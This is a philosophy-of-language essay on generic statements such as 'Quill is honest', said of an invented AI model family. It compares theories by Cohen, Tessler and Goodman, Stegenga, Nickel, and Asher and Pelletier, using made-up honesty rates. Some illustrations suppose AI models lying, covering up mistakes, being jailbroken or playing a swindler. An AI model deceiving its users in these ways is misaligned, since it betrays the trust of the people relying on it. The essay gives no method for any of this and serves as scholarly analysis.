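# Generic Statements About the Character of AI Model Families

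## What is said when a model family is called honest

"Quill is honest" is a generic statement about a family of AI models. It ascribes a trait to the models that a developer releases under one name, without specifying how many of them have it or how often they show it. Quill is an invented family, but people often make claims of this form about real assistants, just as they say that tigers have stripes. They seem to understand one another well enough, but it is much harder to say what would make such a claim true. Linguists and philosophers have studied generic statements since the 1970s, and Cohen (2002) warns at the start of *Genericity* that readers who want definitive answers will be disappointed.

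"Quill is honest" is fairly clearly a claim about more than a single conversation. Suppose a user asks Quill whether a contract contains a hidden fee, and Quill correctly tells her that it does. "Quill told me the truth about the fee" is true because of that exchange. Linguists call such sentences episodic, since their truth depends on whether an event of a certain type took place. Carlson's *Genericity* contrasts them with generic sentences, which express regularities, habits and dispositions. A generic sentence like "Quill is honest" could therefore be false even though Quill told the truth about the fee, and it could be true even if Quill lied to someone else.

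### The terms

A generic statement, or generic, is a general claim about a kind with no word such as "all" or "most". A kind is a category whose members the statement is about, such as tigers or the models sold under one name. A habitual is a general claim about what one individual regularly does, such as "Mary smokes after work". Cohen lists "Mary jogs in the park" among the generics, while Leslie, in *Generics*, leaves habituals out. The distinction is useful here because "Quill is honest", said of a model family, resembles both. Its subject is a kind, but it describes what the members of that kind regularly do.

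A model family consists of the models that a developer releases under one name, whether one after another or side by side. Each released model is a version, with its own weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds). An instance is one running copy of a version in one conversation or task. AI systems can also be divided in other ways. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the thing a user talks to is better understood as a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation thread than as the abstract model or the hardware. *The Artificial Self* lists the instance, the model and the persona as possible boundaries of an AI's identity. Someone who calls Quill honest usually hasn't decided which of these they mean.

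A trait is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way across situations. Honesty is the trait of not asserting what one takes to be false in order to mislead, which makes it distinct from accuracy, or being right. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, shows why the difference matters. *Truthful AI* (2021) gives examples in which GPT-3 repeated common human misconceptions, one of them in reply to a question about what cold weather tells us about global warming. Its training had taught it to imitate what people write, and people write many false things. Those answers were inaccurate, but they are poor evidence that GPT-3 meant to mislead anyone. (How anyone could measure honesty in a model, as opposed to accuracy, is a separate problem.)

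### Why counting does not settle the matter

The generic "ravens are black" is true even though a few ravens are albino. But generics are not just a loose way of saying "all" or "most". People accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although, as Leslie notes, fewer than one mosquito in a hundred carries it, and they reject "books are paperbacks", although over 80% of books are.

A harder case is that people accept "ducks lay eggs" but reject "ducks are female", even though every duck that lays eggs is female, so there must be at least as many female ducks as egg-laying ones. This rules out any theory on which such a sentence is true whenever a large enough share of the kind has the property. Whatever the required share, if enough ducks lay eggs to meet it, enough are female too, so the second sentence can be rejected only for some reason other than numbers.

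No ordinary quantifier matches the meaning of a generic. "All" makes the raven sentence false. "Most" makes the mosquito sentence false and the book sentence true, the reverse of what people judge. "Some" makes the mosquito sentence true, but it also makes "ducks are female" and "books are paperbacks" true. Adverbs fail too, since "books are usually paperbacks" is true and the plain generic is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives a test from Greg Carlson's 1977 work. "All of them" and "most of them" answer the question "How many ravens are black?", but "ravens are black" does not. Likewise, "usually" answers the question of how often Quill is honest, but "Quill is honest" does not.

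Cohen adds cases in which the actual numbers seem not to matter. "Members of this club help each other in emergencies" may be true even if there has never been an emergency. And if every Supreme Court judge happened to have a prime Social Security number, most people would still consider "Supreme Court judges have a prime Social Security number" false, because the pattern would be an accident. A claim about a model family can be like the claim about the club. A developer could be right to call a new version of Quill honest before anyone has used it.

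An experiment by Ryu and colleagues (2022) shows how people trade numbers off against other things. One group rated how acceptable they found each of a set of generics, from −3 (definitely reject) to +3 (definitely accept). Others estimated the property's prevalence, which is the share of the kind's members that have it, and its cue validity, which is how strongly the property points to that kind rather than to similar ones. (If a bird lays eggs, how likely is it to be a duck?) Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, refitted the analysis to the published ratings and obtained the same rule for generics that ascribe a feature to a kind:

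A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

Here A is acceptability, P is prevalence on a scale from 0 to 100, and C is cue validity on a scale from −3 to +3. When cue validity is zero, the predicted rating is positive only if prevalence is above about 45. When cue validity is 2, the rating is positive even if hardly any members have the property. The prevalence at which a generic becomes acceptable therefore depends on its cue validity. Together, the two factors account for 55% of the variance in people's ratings. They fail to predict that people reject "Canadians are right-handed", even though most Canadians are.

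These ratings measure what people accept, and people may accept things that are false. Rachel Sterken, a philosopher of language, thinks they do so with the mosquito sentence. But a theory that dismisses too many ordinary judgements as mistaken also discards the evidence it needs. The safer conclusion is that no ordinary quantifier gives the meaning of a generic. It is still disputed whether an unusual one does. The standard view in linguistics, according to *MGen* (2025), is that generics contain an unpronounced operator, "Gen", which works somewhat like "usually". *Generics are not quantificational* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Almotahari and colleagues, 2026) uses evidence from language models to argue that generics do not quantify at all. The odd cases also occur outside philosophers' examples. *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (Cilleruelo et al., 2025) collected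 generics from real texts and found that about 20% of those analysed made only weak generalisations.

So even a good figure for how often Quill is honest is not enough to determine whether "Quill is honest" is true.

### Lasting and passing, members and kind

Some predicates, such as "is intelligent" or "knows French", describe properties that a thing normally has for a long time, while others, such as "is drunk" or "is speaking French", describe passing conditions. The two kinds differ in grammar, so "John saw Bill drunk" is good English but "John saw Bill intelligent" is not. They also affect how we understand a plural subject. "Students are intelligent" is about students in general, whereas "students are drunk" reports that some particular students are.

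"Honest" mainly describes a lasting property, while "lying now" describes a passing one. "Quill models are lying to customers" is about particular models on a particular day, and one proven case is enough to make it more or less true. "Quill models are honest" is a general claim that gets very little support from a single proven case of honesty. The verb form alone can mark the difference. Krifka (2002), in *Generizität*, contrasts "Berta speaks French" with "Berta is speaking French", and "Quill lies" differs from "Quill is lying" in the same way. The boundary is not sharp, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges with the example of a teetotaller who is sober all his life. A user who says "Quill was honest with me about the fee" is using "honest" to describe a passing property.

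A second distinction is whether a statement ascribes a property to the members of a kind or to the kind itself. "Tigers are striped" seems to be about individual tigers, and to be true because enough of them are striped. "Dodos are extinct" must be about the kind, because no individual dodo can be extinct. Adding an adverb separates the two, since "tigers are usually striped" makes sense and "dodos are usually extinct" does not. "Quill is widespread" and "Quill has gone through five versions" are about the kind, because neither could be true of a single running copy. "Quill is usually honest" makes sense, which suggests that the honesty claim is about the members, although some philosophers hold that even "tigers are striped" ascribes its property directly to the kind.

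### How many generalisations one sentence contains

If the claim does concern the members, it generalises at more than one level. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken 2025) points out that "birds fly" has a doubly generic reading: it generalises over birds, and for each bird over the occasions on which it flies. "Quill is honest" has at least one more layer. It means something like this: generally, for versions of Quill, it is true that generally, for instances of that version, it is true that generally, in that instance's conversations, the model does not try to mislead by asserting what it takes to be false. (An instance working on a long task may deal with several people. If an instance has only one conversation, the claim generalises over the exchanges within it.) Each "generally" is a placeholder for whatever the right theory of generics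 specifies.

Exceptions can therefore occur at any level. An instance that is otherwise truthful may lie in one conversation. Another may mislead everyone it deals with because of something in its initial instructions. A whole version may come out of training with a tendency to deceive that its predecessors lacked. In everyday speech, all three are cases of Quill being dishonest, but it is far from obvious that they count equally against the claim that Quill is honest. A theory designed for ravens need not address this question, since a raven's color does not change from one occasion to the next.

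### Name, plural and "the assistant"

The claim also comes in several grammatical forms, which are not quite interchangeable. Most often the subject is a bare name, "Quill". A name can refer to a kind, as in Krifka's example *Raphus cucullatus*, the scientific name of the dodo. But "Quill" is ambiguous in a way that the Latin name is not, because people also use it for the version they have and for the instance on the screen. When said only of that instance, "Quill is honest" is closer to a habitual, like a remark about Mary.

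The plural "Quill models are honest" explicitly refers to many members, but plurals of this sort still resemble names in some respects. Cohen cites the observation that one can say "machine guns are so-called because they fire automatically", just as one can say that a person with an apt name is so-called for a reason, but one cannot say "a machine gun is so-called because it fires automatically".

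The definite singular, "the assistant is honest", can refer to one particular assistant or to the type in general. The general reading usually requires a kind that people already recognise. "The Coke bottle has a narrow neck" works as a generic, but "the green bottle has a narrow neck" does not, a contrast linguists credit to Barbara Partee. By the same reasoning, the better known the product becomes, the easier it should be to read "the Quill assistant" generically. The indefinite singular is also possible, but it sounds more like a rule. "A gentleman opens doors for ladies" states a norm, and "a Quill model is honest" sounds like a standard a developer might repeat to staff who had just produced a dishonest model.

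### Quill in figures

Theories of generics are easier to compare when they are applied to the same facts. The invented figures below divide Quill's conversations into ordinary ones, ones in which somebody presses the model to mislead, and jailbroken ones. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to act against its trained restrictions without changing its weights. Quill's rivals, taken together, have the same mix of conversations.

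| Type of conversation | Share of all conversations | Quill honest | Rivals honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 96% | 94% |
| Pressured to mislead | 9% | 60% | 45% |
| Jailbroken | 1% | 10% | 15% |
| Overall | 100% | 91.9% | 88.8% |

The overall rates weight each row by its share of conversations:

Quill: (0.90 × 96) + (0.09 × 60) + (0.01 × 10) = 86.4 + 5.4 + 0.1 = 91.9%

Rivals: (0.90 × 94) + (0.09 × 45) + (0.01 × 15) = 84.6 + 4.05 + 0.15 = 88.8%

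Quill is therefore dishonest in 810 of 10,000 conversations: 360 ordinary, 360 pressured and 90 jailbroken. Pressured conversations are a tenth as common as ordinary ones but produce as many exceptions. Quill is honest more often than its rivals, by 3.1 percentage points overall and 15 under pressure, but slightly less often when jailbroken.

For simplicity, the table counts conversations as the members of the kind, which hides the levels described above. A rate of 91.9% could mean that every version of Quill is honest in 91.9% of its conversations, or that half the conversations run on a version that scores 99.9% and half on one that scores 83.9%. Counting by conversation also gives more weight to versions with more traffic. If a new version carried 1% of the traffic and lied in every conversation, the family's rate would fall only from 91.9% to about 91.0%.

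There are five competing views of what "Quill is honest" means. The first is that it describes how often Quill is honest, either in absolute terms or compared with its rivals. The second is that a normal or properly made Quill model is honest, even if defective ones are not. The third, which draws most on psychology, is that honesty is characteristic of Quill, part of what people understand that kind of model to be. The fourth is that the sentence describes a single thing, either one character that all the models present or the kind itself, rather than a count or sample of the models. The fifth is that the sentence has no fixed meaning of this sort, and what it asserts depends on who says it, to whom and for what purpose.

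## The view that the claim is about how often the family is honest

Ariel Cohen, a linguist at Ben-Gurion University, has developed the fullest version of the view that generics describe rates. He treats a generic as a judgement of probability. "Birds fly" is about how likely an arbitrarily chosen bird is to fly, and "Quill is honest" is about how likely Quill is to be honest in an arbitrarily chosen conversation. A plain count of members fails on the examples of the ducks and the paperbacks, so Cohen adds rules about which members to count, what figure the result must exceed and how evenly the property must be spread.

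### More likely than not

Cohen thinks that generics have two readings, and he calls the simpler one absolute. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, "Ks are F" is true on this reading if

P(F | K, and has some property in Alt(F)) > 0.5

Alt(F) is the set of properties that count as alternatives in the context. For laying eggs, these are ways of reproducing, such as bearing live young. Male ducks reproduce in none of these ways, so they are not counted, and nearly all the remaining ducks lay eggs. The alternative to being female is being male. Every duck is one or the other, so all are counted, and the share that is female is about half, which is not more than 0.5. Cohen can therefore accept "ducks lay eggs" and reject "ducks are female".

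For "Quill is honest", the obvious alternative is being dishonest. Every conversation in the invented figures counts as one or the other, so the probability is 0.919 and the claim is true. Choosing different alternatives can change the probability. Suppose that in 3,000 of every 10,000 conversations Quill only corrects commas or does something similar, and that these count as honest simply because Quill asserted nothing. If the alternatives are telling the truth and lying, those conversations are excluded because Quill does neither. All 810 dishonest conversations remain, so Quill is honest in 6,190 of the remaining 7,000, and the probability falls to about 0.884.

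A threshold of 0.5 seems much too low for honesty, since a family that lied in 49 conversations out of 100 would pass. Cohen replies in *Generics, Frequency Adverbs, and Probability* that people who use generics suggest a substantial majority, as people who say "most" do. His example is "Most Israeli voters voted for Netanyahu in 1996", which is true but misleading because Netanyahu got less than 51% of the vote. That may be right about voters, but a customer who learned that her assistant lied in 49% of its conversations would probably call "it's honest" false, not just misleading.

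Cohen means a long-run frequency, not the share of honest conversations so far. It is the figure the share would settle on if the series of conversations went on indefinitely and the frequency stayed roughly as it is around the present. This definition excludes accidents like the judges with prime Social Security numbers, since nobody expects future judges to continue the pattern. Similarly, if Quill told the truth in its first hundred conversations only because nobody had asked it anything awkward, "Quill is honest" might still be false.

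Cohen also holds that generics presuppose a regular distribution over time. "John jogs in the park" is odd if John jogged daily for a month and then stayed away for three years. If Quill had 10,000 conversations spread evenly over a year, about 833 would fall in each month, and a faulty update could put all 810 dishonest ones in March. Quill would still have been honest in 91.9% of the year's conversations, but "Quill is honest" would be odd because Quill had been dishonest in nearly every conversation for a month.

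### More likely than the rivals

Many true generics fail the absolute test however one chooses the alternatives. Cohen's examples include "the Frenchman eats horsemeat", which is true of few Frenchmen, and "Bulgarians are good weightlifters", which is true of very few Bulgarians. He gives these a relative reading. A Frenchman may be unlikely to eat horsemeat, but he is more likely to eat it than someone of an arbitrary other nationality. The relative test keeps the restriction to Alt(F) but replaces 0.5 with the probability of F among Alt(K), the rival kinds in the context. Quill passes this test too, since its probability of F is 0.919 and its rivals' is 0.888.

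Quill's rivals are honest in 88.8% of their conversations, so "the rivals are honest" is true on the absolute reading. They are dishonest in 11.2%, compared with 8.1% for Quill, so "the rivals are dishonest" is true on the relative reading. A satisfied customer could therefore call the rivals honest, a dissatisfied one could call them dishonest, and both could be right.

Which reading a listener should choose depends on what she wants to know. In *Relative Readings*, Cohen extends the relative reading from "many" to "often" and to generics, and makes it depend on alternatives that the context supplies. Talk about AI products constantly supplies such alternatives. A buyer who asks whether Quill is honest usually has two or three other assistants in mind and wants to know which one to pay for. If every family she is considering is honest in most conversations, the claim is true of each of them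 on the absolute reading, so that reading can't help her choose. She has good reason to take "Quill is honest" to mean that it is more honest than the others. The absolute reading is more useful to someone who has already bought Quill and wants to know whether to believe what it has just told her.

### Homogeneity

With only these two readings, Cohen would still have to count "books are paperbacks" as true. He rules it out by also requiring the kind to be homogeneous, a condition he sets out in most detail in *Generics and Mental Representations* (2004). For every psychologically salient way of dividing the kind, the probability must be high in every part or low in every part. Books fail this condition because they divide saliently into paperbacks and hardbacks, and no hardback is a paperback. "Books are usually paperbacks" is acceptable because adverbs like "usually" carry no such condition.

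Cohen gives the example of a friend who is nervous about visiting Israel because she speaks only English. He reassures her by saying "Israelis speak English". If she then spends her whole visit in a town where nobody speaks it, she can fairly accuse him of misleading her, even if most Israelis speak English. Had he said "Israelis generally speak English", she would have no complaint. A law firm could be in her position if it bought Quill because it was told "Quill is honest", then used it with clients who constantly pressed it to shade the truth. Quill would be honest in 60% of the firm's conversations, and the firm might well feel that "Quill is usually honest" would have been fairer.

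The condition applies to both readings, with these results for Quill:

| Conversations | Quill | Rivals | Absolute: above 0.5? | Relative: above rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.96 | 0.94 | Yes | Yes |
| Pressured to mislead | 0.60 | 0.45 | Yes | Yes |
| Jailbroken | 0.10 | 0.15 | No | No |
| All | 0.919 | 0.888 | Yes | Yes |

If jailbroken use is a salient division, "Quill is honest" fails on both readings because of 1% of the conversations. Cohen regards such sentences as odd rather than false, like sentences that take something untrue for granted, though he says his argument doesn't depend on this. His informal wording of the condition, that the probability should be "roughly the same" in every part, is stricter than his formal definition, which requires only that the probability be high in each part. A probability of 0.60 is just high enough for the formal definition, but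 0.96 and 0.60 are too far apart for the informal one, so the claim would fail it even if nobody had ever jailbroken Quill.

The account then depends on which divisions are salient, which Cohen uses psychology to explain. People represent some categories as a tree of sub-kinds and others as a space with dimensions such as size. A predicate that names a sub-kind tends to bring the tree to mind. "Bees are workers" sounds odd, although almost all bees are workers, because it makes people divide bees into workers, queens and drones. "Bees collect pollen" is true of the same bees and sounds fine. Similarly, "mammals have a placenta" sounds better than "mammals are placental mammals". Marsupials vary widely in size and ferocity, so people who picture mammals along those dimensions find roughly the same share of placental mammals throughout.

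"Honest" doesn't name a sub-kind of conversation, so a listener may divide Quill's conversations by topic and length. If jailbreaks are equally common in all of these groups, Quill is about 92% honest in each. But the listener may also divide conversations by how hard the user is trying to make the model misbehave, and honesty drops to 10% where users try hardest. Grammar alone doesn't decide the matter, since "bees are sterile" also has an adjective and Cohen lists it among the bad sentences. On his account, a security tester and someone who asks Quill for recipes could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the generic is acceptable.

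It is doubtful that people apply this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2010 experiment by Cimpian, Gelman and Brandone, not designed to test homogeneity, in which adults readily accepted generics about a property that only one salient part of a kind had. Cohen could reply that when only one sex has a property, the alternatives exclude the other sex, as they do for ducks. But the same experimenters found that people accepted a generic no more readily when the property belonged to one sex than when half the members had it regardless of sex. If people were leaving out one sex, they should have accepted the generic more readily in the first case. Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and Stockall have reported some evidence on the other side.

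If Cohen gave up homogeneity, he could not rule out "books are paperbacks". The jailbreaks would also become almost irrelevant to the claim about Quill, because excluding them would only raise the share of conversations in which the family is honest from 91.9% to 92.7%.

### A threshold that nobody states

Tessler and Goodman (2016), in *The Language of Generalization*, keep the idea that a generic is about prevalence but give up the fixed threshold. On their model a generic is true if the prevalence p exceeds some threshold θ, and the sentence leaves θ open, much as "tall" leaves open how tall. The listener considers all the possible thresholds and combines them with what she already believes about how common the property is in comparable kinds:

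L(p, θ | generic) ∝ P(θ) × P(p) if p > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here P(p) is her prior belief about prevalence, P(θ) is her belief about the threshold, and L is what she believes after hearing the generic. If θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it lies below a given p is p. She therefore multiplies the prior weight of each possible rate by the rate itself, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

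Suppose a listener knows nothing about Quill, but believes that comparable families are honest in 50%, 70% or 90% of their conversations, and considers the three rates equally likely. Then somebody tells her that Quill is honest.

| Honest rate | Prior weight | Weight × rate | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.333 | 0.233 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.43 |

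Her expected rate rises only from 0.70 to 0.74. Suppose instead that the claim is "Quill covers up its mistakes", and that she believes 80% of families do this in 1% of conversations and the other 20% do it in 30%. Her expected rate before the claim is (0.8 × 0.01) + (0.2 × 0.30) = 0.068. After the claim, the weights are 0.008/0.068 = 0.12 and 0.060/0.068 = 0.88, and the expected rate is 0.27. Her estimate nearly quadruples, even though the two claims have the same form, because she already expected a good deal of honesty but expected frequent cover-ups from only a few families.

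The model also covers the speaker, who compares what the listener would believe after the generic with what she would believe after silence. In the simplified case this comparison comes down to a short formula. Hearing the generic multiplies the weight of each rate p by p/m, where m is the average rate in comparable families. If the speaker is only moderately careful about being informative (Tessler and Goodman's parameter λ, set here to 1), the probability that she endorses the generic is

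p / (p + m)

The predicted endorsement is above 0.5 only when the family is honest more often than average, which fits Tessler and Goodman's remark that they treat all generics as relative. This also accounts for the result they report for "robins are female". About half of robins are female, as are about half of the members of almost every other animal kind, so the sentence is uninformative and its predicted endorsement is 0.5.

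For Quill, with its rivals' 0.888 as the average, the formula gives 0.919/(0.919 + 0.888) = 0.51. Setting λ to 5, which makes the speaker much more careful, raises this only to 0.54. For a family that covers up its mistakes in 30% of conversations, against an average of 0.068, the formula gives 0.82 even with λ at 1. So the model predicts stronger endorsement for remarks about a rare vice than for remarks about a common virtue, without a special rule for striking properties. Even a property with a high rate can get a low endorsement if the average is higher. Tessler and Goodman predict an endorsement of only about 0.4 for "sharks don't eat people", because the sentence suggests that sharks are as harmless as other animals, almost none of which eat people. A family that was honest 95% of the time in an industry that averaged 99% would be in a similar position.

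The open threshold also helps with "elephants live in Africa and Asia", a sentence that the philosopher Bernhard Nickel raised against majority theories. Those theories would require more than half of elephants to live in each place, which is impossible. In Tessler and Goodman's model, the listener first supposes that most elephants live in Africa, then lowers her estimate when she hears "and Asia". "Quill models run on phones and in data centres" would work the same way.

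Tessler and Goodman asked 96 people online to agree or disagree with thirty generics about animals. People agreed 93% of the time with sentences the first author had classed as true, 8% of the time with the false ones, and 38% of the time with the doubtful ones. Agreement varied along a continuum, which Tessler and Goodman take as evidence against any theory on which generics are simply true or false. That doesn't quite follow, because participants could only agree or disagree, and a rate of 38% could also come from people who each had a definite opinion but disagreed with one another. Cohen saw something similar when he informally asked people about "birds fly". Some hesitated because of penguins, though almost everyone agreed that birds usually fly.

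### Five forms instead of two

*The Natural Probability Theory of Stereotypes* (Stegenga 2024, *Diametros*) defends the probabilistic approach by adding to Cohen's list of readings. The paper is about stereotypes of groups of people, but its readings are meant for generics in general and apply to Quill with little difficulty.

| Form | Condition | "Quill is honest" |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | P(honest given Quill) = 1 | False |
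| Absolute | P(honest given Quill) > x, with x at least 0.5 | True if x is below 0.919 |
| Relative | P(honest given Quill) / P(honest given rival) > y, with y at least 1 | True if y is below 1.035 |
| Unique capacity | P(Quill given honest) = 1 | False, since rivals are honest too |
| Capacity | P(honest given Quill) > 0 | True after one honest conversation |

Context sets x and y, which answers an objection by Nicholas Asher and Francis Jeffry Pelletier. They point out that a coin with a 50.000000001% chance of heads doesn't "normally" land heads. Stegenga agrees and replies that x must be a good deal higher in that context. Similarly for y, he says that if one country had 1.0007 times the usual share of redheads, nobody would say that its people are redheads. Quill's ratio of 1.035 is higher but still small, which casts some doubt on the relative reading of "Quill is honest". But on the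 same figures, the rivals are dishonest 1.38 times as often as Quill, so a speaker who wanted to emphasize Quill's lead would do better to call the rivals dishonest than to call Quill honest.

Stegenga says the form depends on the speaker's intentions and what an informed listener would make of them. He adds that listeners often choose the form that makes the sentence true. This makes the account hard to refute, since the capacity form can make almost any such sentence true. For example, one lie would be enough to make "Quill is dishonest" true. But Stegenga calls the capacity form very weak, and it is clearly not what people mean when they praise or condemn an assistant.

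### Autism, fleas and Dutch sailors

Sarah-Jane Leslie's best-known objection concerns rare properties that only one kind has. Leslie (2007) observes that humans are the only species with autistic members, yet people do not accept "humans are autistic" or "humans are one-legged". Both should be true on the relative reading, and homogeneity does not obviously help. If Quill switched to Latin in one conversation in a million and no other assistant ever did, "Quill speaks Latin to its users" would likewise have to be true on that reading.

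Stegenga replies that nobody who understood the sentence would give it the relative reading. They would take it to mean that some humans are autistic, or that only humans are. He adds that the relative form is undefined here because it would mean dividing by zero. The second point is weak because Cohen's own version compares two probabilities without dividing them, and a single autistic chimpanzee would make the ratio defined and enormous without making the sentence any better. The first point explains how somebody could hear the sentence as true, but Leslie observed that people hear it as false. Tessler and Goodman's model seems to have the same difficulty, at least in the simplified form above, since even a 1% rate is far above an average close to zero.

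Leslie also discusses the claim "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus." If fleas carried the virus more often and multiplied until they outnumbered all other insects, mosquitoes would no longer be likelier to carry it than an arbitrary insect. The relative reading would then make the claim false, although people could still catch the virus from mosquitoes. Something similar could easily happen to Quill. Suppose a new assistant, honest in 99% of its conversations, took 80% of the rivals' traffic. The rivals' rate would rise to (0.8 × 99) + (0.2 × 88.8) = 97.0%, and Quill would no longer count as honest on the relative reading even though its own behavior had not changed.

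Stegenga, using malaria as his example, answers that the contrast class can vary, since university students are youthful even though kindergarten pupils are more so. He adds that after the fleas take over, the sentence may express only a capacity. The capacity reading is too weak to help with honesty. But the case is a weaker objection to claims about products than to claims about insects. People accept that a fast computer stops being fast when everyone else's improves, and a buyer comparing assistants may want "honest" to work the same way. Quill would also remain honest on the absolute reading, which was never available for the mosquitoes.

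Nickel objects to the relative reading with a case about a group that contains extremes. Suppose that a larger share of the Dutch than of the Germans or the French are among the best sailors in the world, but that most Dutch sailors are very bad at sailing. "Dutchmen are good sailors" then seems false, but the relative reading makes it true.

A model family could easily fit this pattern. Suppose it has five versions with equal traffic, one honest in 99.5% of its conversations and four in 40%. Among its rivals, one version in twenty reaches 99.5%, and the others reach 90%. If an honest version is one that scores at least 99%, a fifth of this family's versions are honest, compared with a twentieth of the rivals', so the family counts as honest on the relative reading. Yet only 51.9% of its conversations are honest, compared with 90.5% for the rivals. Cohen has two replies that he lacks in the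 case of the sailors. He can count conversations instead of versions, which makes the family less honest than its rivals. He can also appeal to homogeneity if users choose versions by name from a menu, because the versions are then a salient division and four of the five fail. If the developer assigns users to versions without telling them, this second reply may be unavailable.

Stegenga does not share Nickel's intuition. He thinks "Argentinians are good tango dancers" is true even though most Argentinians can't dance the tango well, and useful to a dancer from Kyiv who is deciding where to spend her winter holiday. He admits that the sentence about Dutch sailors would not help predict a boat race between Dutch and Belarusian people picked at random from the streets of London. But the dancer can choose her partners. Similarly, a developer who can choose the excellent version might reasonably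 call the family honest. A customer who rings a helpline can't choose which version answers, so the claim would not help them predict whether that version is honest.

### How much of the rate belongs to Quill

Stegenga also requires what he calls naturalness, which no rate can establish. Facts about the group must constrain its members to have the property, at least to some degree. "Russians vote for a person whose first name is Vladimir" fits the statistics but doesn't reflect a deep-seated disposition. He admits that naturalness has no well-defined scale and that people will disagree about how much of it a generic needs.

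The requirement matters for Quill because its rate of honesty depends partly on its users. It is honest in 91.9% of conversations when 9% of them involve pressure to mislead. If that share rose to 49%, and ordinary conversations fell to 50%, the same models would be honest in 77.5% of conversations (48 + 29.4 + 0.1). Using a long-run frequency does not remove the problem, because someone still has to decide what mixture of users the long run contains. If "Quill is honest" is supposed to be about Quill rather than its users, the view needs an account of which conditions test the models fairly.

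## The view that the claim is about normal or properly made members

We could decide which conditions test Quill fairly by making them part of what the claim means. In the 1990s Nicholas Asher, Michael Morreau and Francis Jeffry Pelletier proposed that "Ks are F" is true when each K would be F if things went as normally as possible for it. Some dogs have three legs, but each of them would have four if it had never had a birth defect or an accident, so "dogs have four legs" is true. Likewise, "Quill is honest" is true when each instance of Quill would be honest if things went as normally as possible for it. The share of conversations in which Quill is actually honest doesn't directly affect whether the claim is true.

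### What would happen if all went normally

Asher and Pelletier (2012), in *More Truths about Generic Truth*, write such claims as a conditional inside a generalisation. For Quill this gives

∀x(Quill(x) > Honest(x))

Here ∀x means "for everything x", and > is a weak "if... then" that looks only at situations in which x is a normal case of the first part. A fuller version generalises over conversations as well:

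∀x(Quill(x) > ∀e(C(e) > Honest(x, e)))

This formula means that if x is a normal instance of Quill, then x is honest in any conversation e that is a normal occasion for honesty. C(e) is the condition that e is such an occasion.

A Quill instance that has gone wrong doesn't refute the claim, because the formula concerns how that instance would behave if it were a normal Quill. Asher and Pelletier even allow "ravens are normally black" to be true if all ravens are red, provided that each would be black if it were a normal raven. On Cohen's account, "Quill is honest" became odd when a faulty update caused Quill to tell all of a year's lies in March. On the normality account, the sentence may simply be true, since the update interfered with models that would otherwise have been honest.

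Whether a thing is normal also depends on how one describes it. Asher and Pelletier's example is Opus, a penguin who can be a normal penguin only by being an abnormal bird. Suppose a bank has an instance of Quill play a swindler in calls to its staff, who don't know which callers are simulated. That instance may be a normal Quill swindler but an abnormal Quill. So "Quill swindlers deceive people" and "Quill is honest" can both be true, even though the instance is both a Quill swindler and a Quill.

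Comparisons are harder for the account to explain. Asher and Pelletier discuss "girls do better in school than boys". On one version of their analysis, Alice does better than Bob in any situation where she is a normal girl and he is a normal boy. But Asher and Pelletier admit that averages don't fit easily into their framework, and one of them hears the sentence as a claim about averages. A buyer who says that Quill is more honest than its rivals is almost certainly comparing averages too. She need not think that every normal instance of Quill is more honest than every normal instance of a rival.

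### From the family to this conversation

The normality account does better with the conclusions that people draw from generics. Somebody who accepts "Quill is honest" can reason as follows:

1. Quill is honest.
2. This is Quill.
3. So, presumably, this is honest.

The conclusion is reasonable but could be false even if both premises are true. Logicians call such reasoning defeasible, or non-monotonic. Ordinary deduction is monotonic, which Kirkpatrick and Sterken define to mean that if a set of premises Γ supports a conclusion φ, then Γ together with any further premises Δ still supports φ. The inference about Quill is not monotonic. If the user learns that somebody has jailbroken this instance, she should stop presuming that it is honest, but she needn't give up either premise. If the first premise were "every instance of Quill is always honest", she would have to keep the conclusion or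 reject a premise.

The account explains why the inference is reasonable. The generic describes how an instance behaves if things go normally for it, and the user has no reason to think anything abnormal has happened to this instance. Asher and Pelletier argue that a claim about probability gives weaker support. People who hear that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies, but they don't conclude this from "a bird is more likely than not to fly". Cohen also wants to keep the inference, and holds in *Default Reasoning and Generics* (1997) that a default rule is good exactly when the matching generic is true, so "birds fly" gives a good rule and "birds drive trucks" doesn't.

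The inference is safer for one conversation than for many. A user who has ten conversations with Quill can presume that each is honest. But if Quill's overall rate applies to her and the conversations are independent, the chance that all ten are honest is 0.919¹⁰, or about 43%, so she would be wrong to presume that Quill has never lied to her.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken also find that language models struggle to distinguish defeasible reasoning from deduction and generics from universal generalisations. A model that read "Quill is honest" in a product description might therefore treat it as a guarantee.

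### More than one way of being normal

Nickel (2008), in *Generics and the Ways of Normality*, points out that some kinds have several normal forms. "Cats are black, white and ginger" is true, though most cats are not black, most are not white and most are not ginger. The "and" can't mean "or", because the sentence implies that cats are black, and it doesn't imply that cats are black, white, ginger and paisley. Nickel proposes that being black, being white and being ginger are three different ways of being a normally coloured cat.

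Someone who says "ravens are black" usually suggests that black is the only normal colour for ravens. Nickel argues that listeners infer this because a helpful speaker would have mentioned any other normal colours. The suggestion that there is only one normal colour disappears if a teacher asks what colours cats are and a pupil answers "cats are black", since the teacher can reply "excellent, any others?"

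Nickel later developed the theory in a book, and Sterken's review of it, *Between Logic and the World*, gives the resulting truth conditions. Leaving aside a part about possible situations, "Ks are F" is true if there is a way of being a normal K with respect to F-ness such that all Ks normal in this way are F. The words "with respect to" serve the same purpose as Cohen's alternatives. "Birds lay eggs" concerns how birds produce offspring and "birds are female" concerns their sex, so the first doesn't imply the second.

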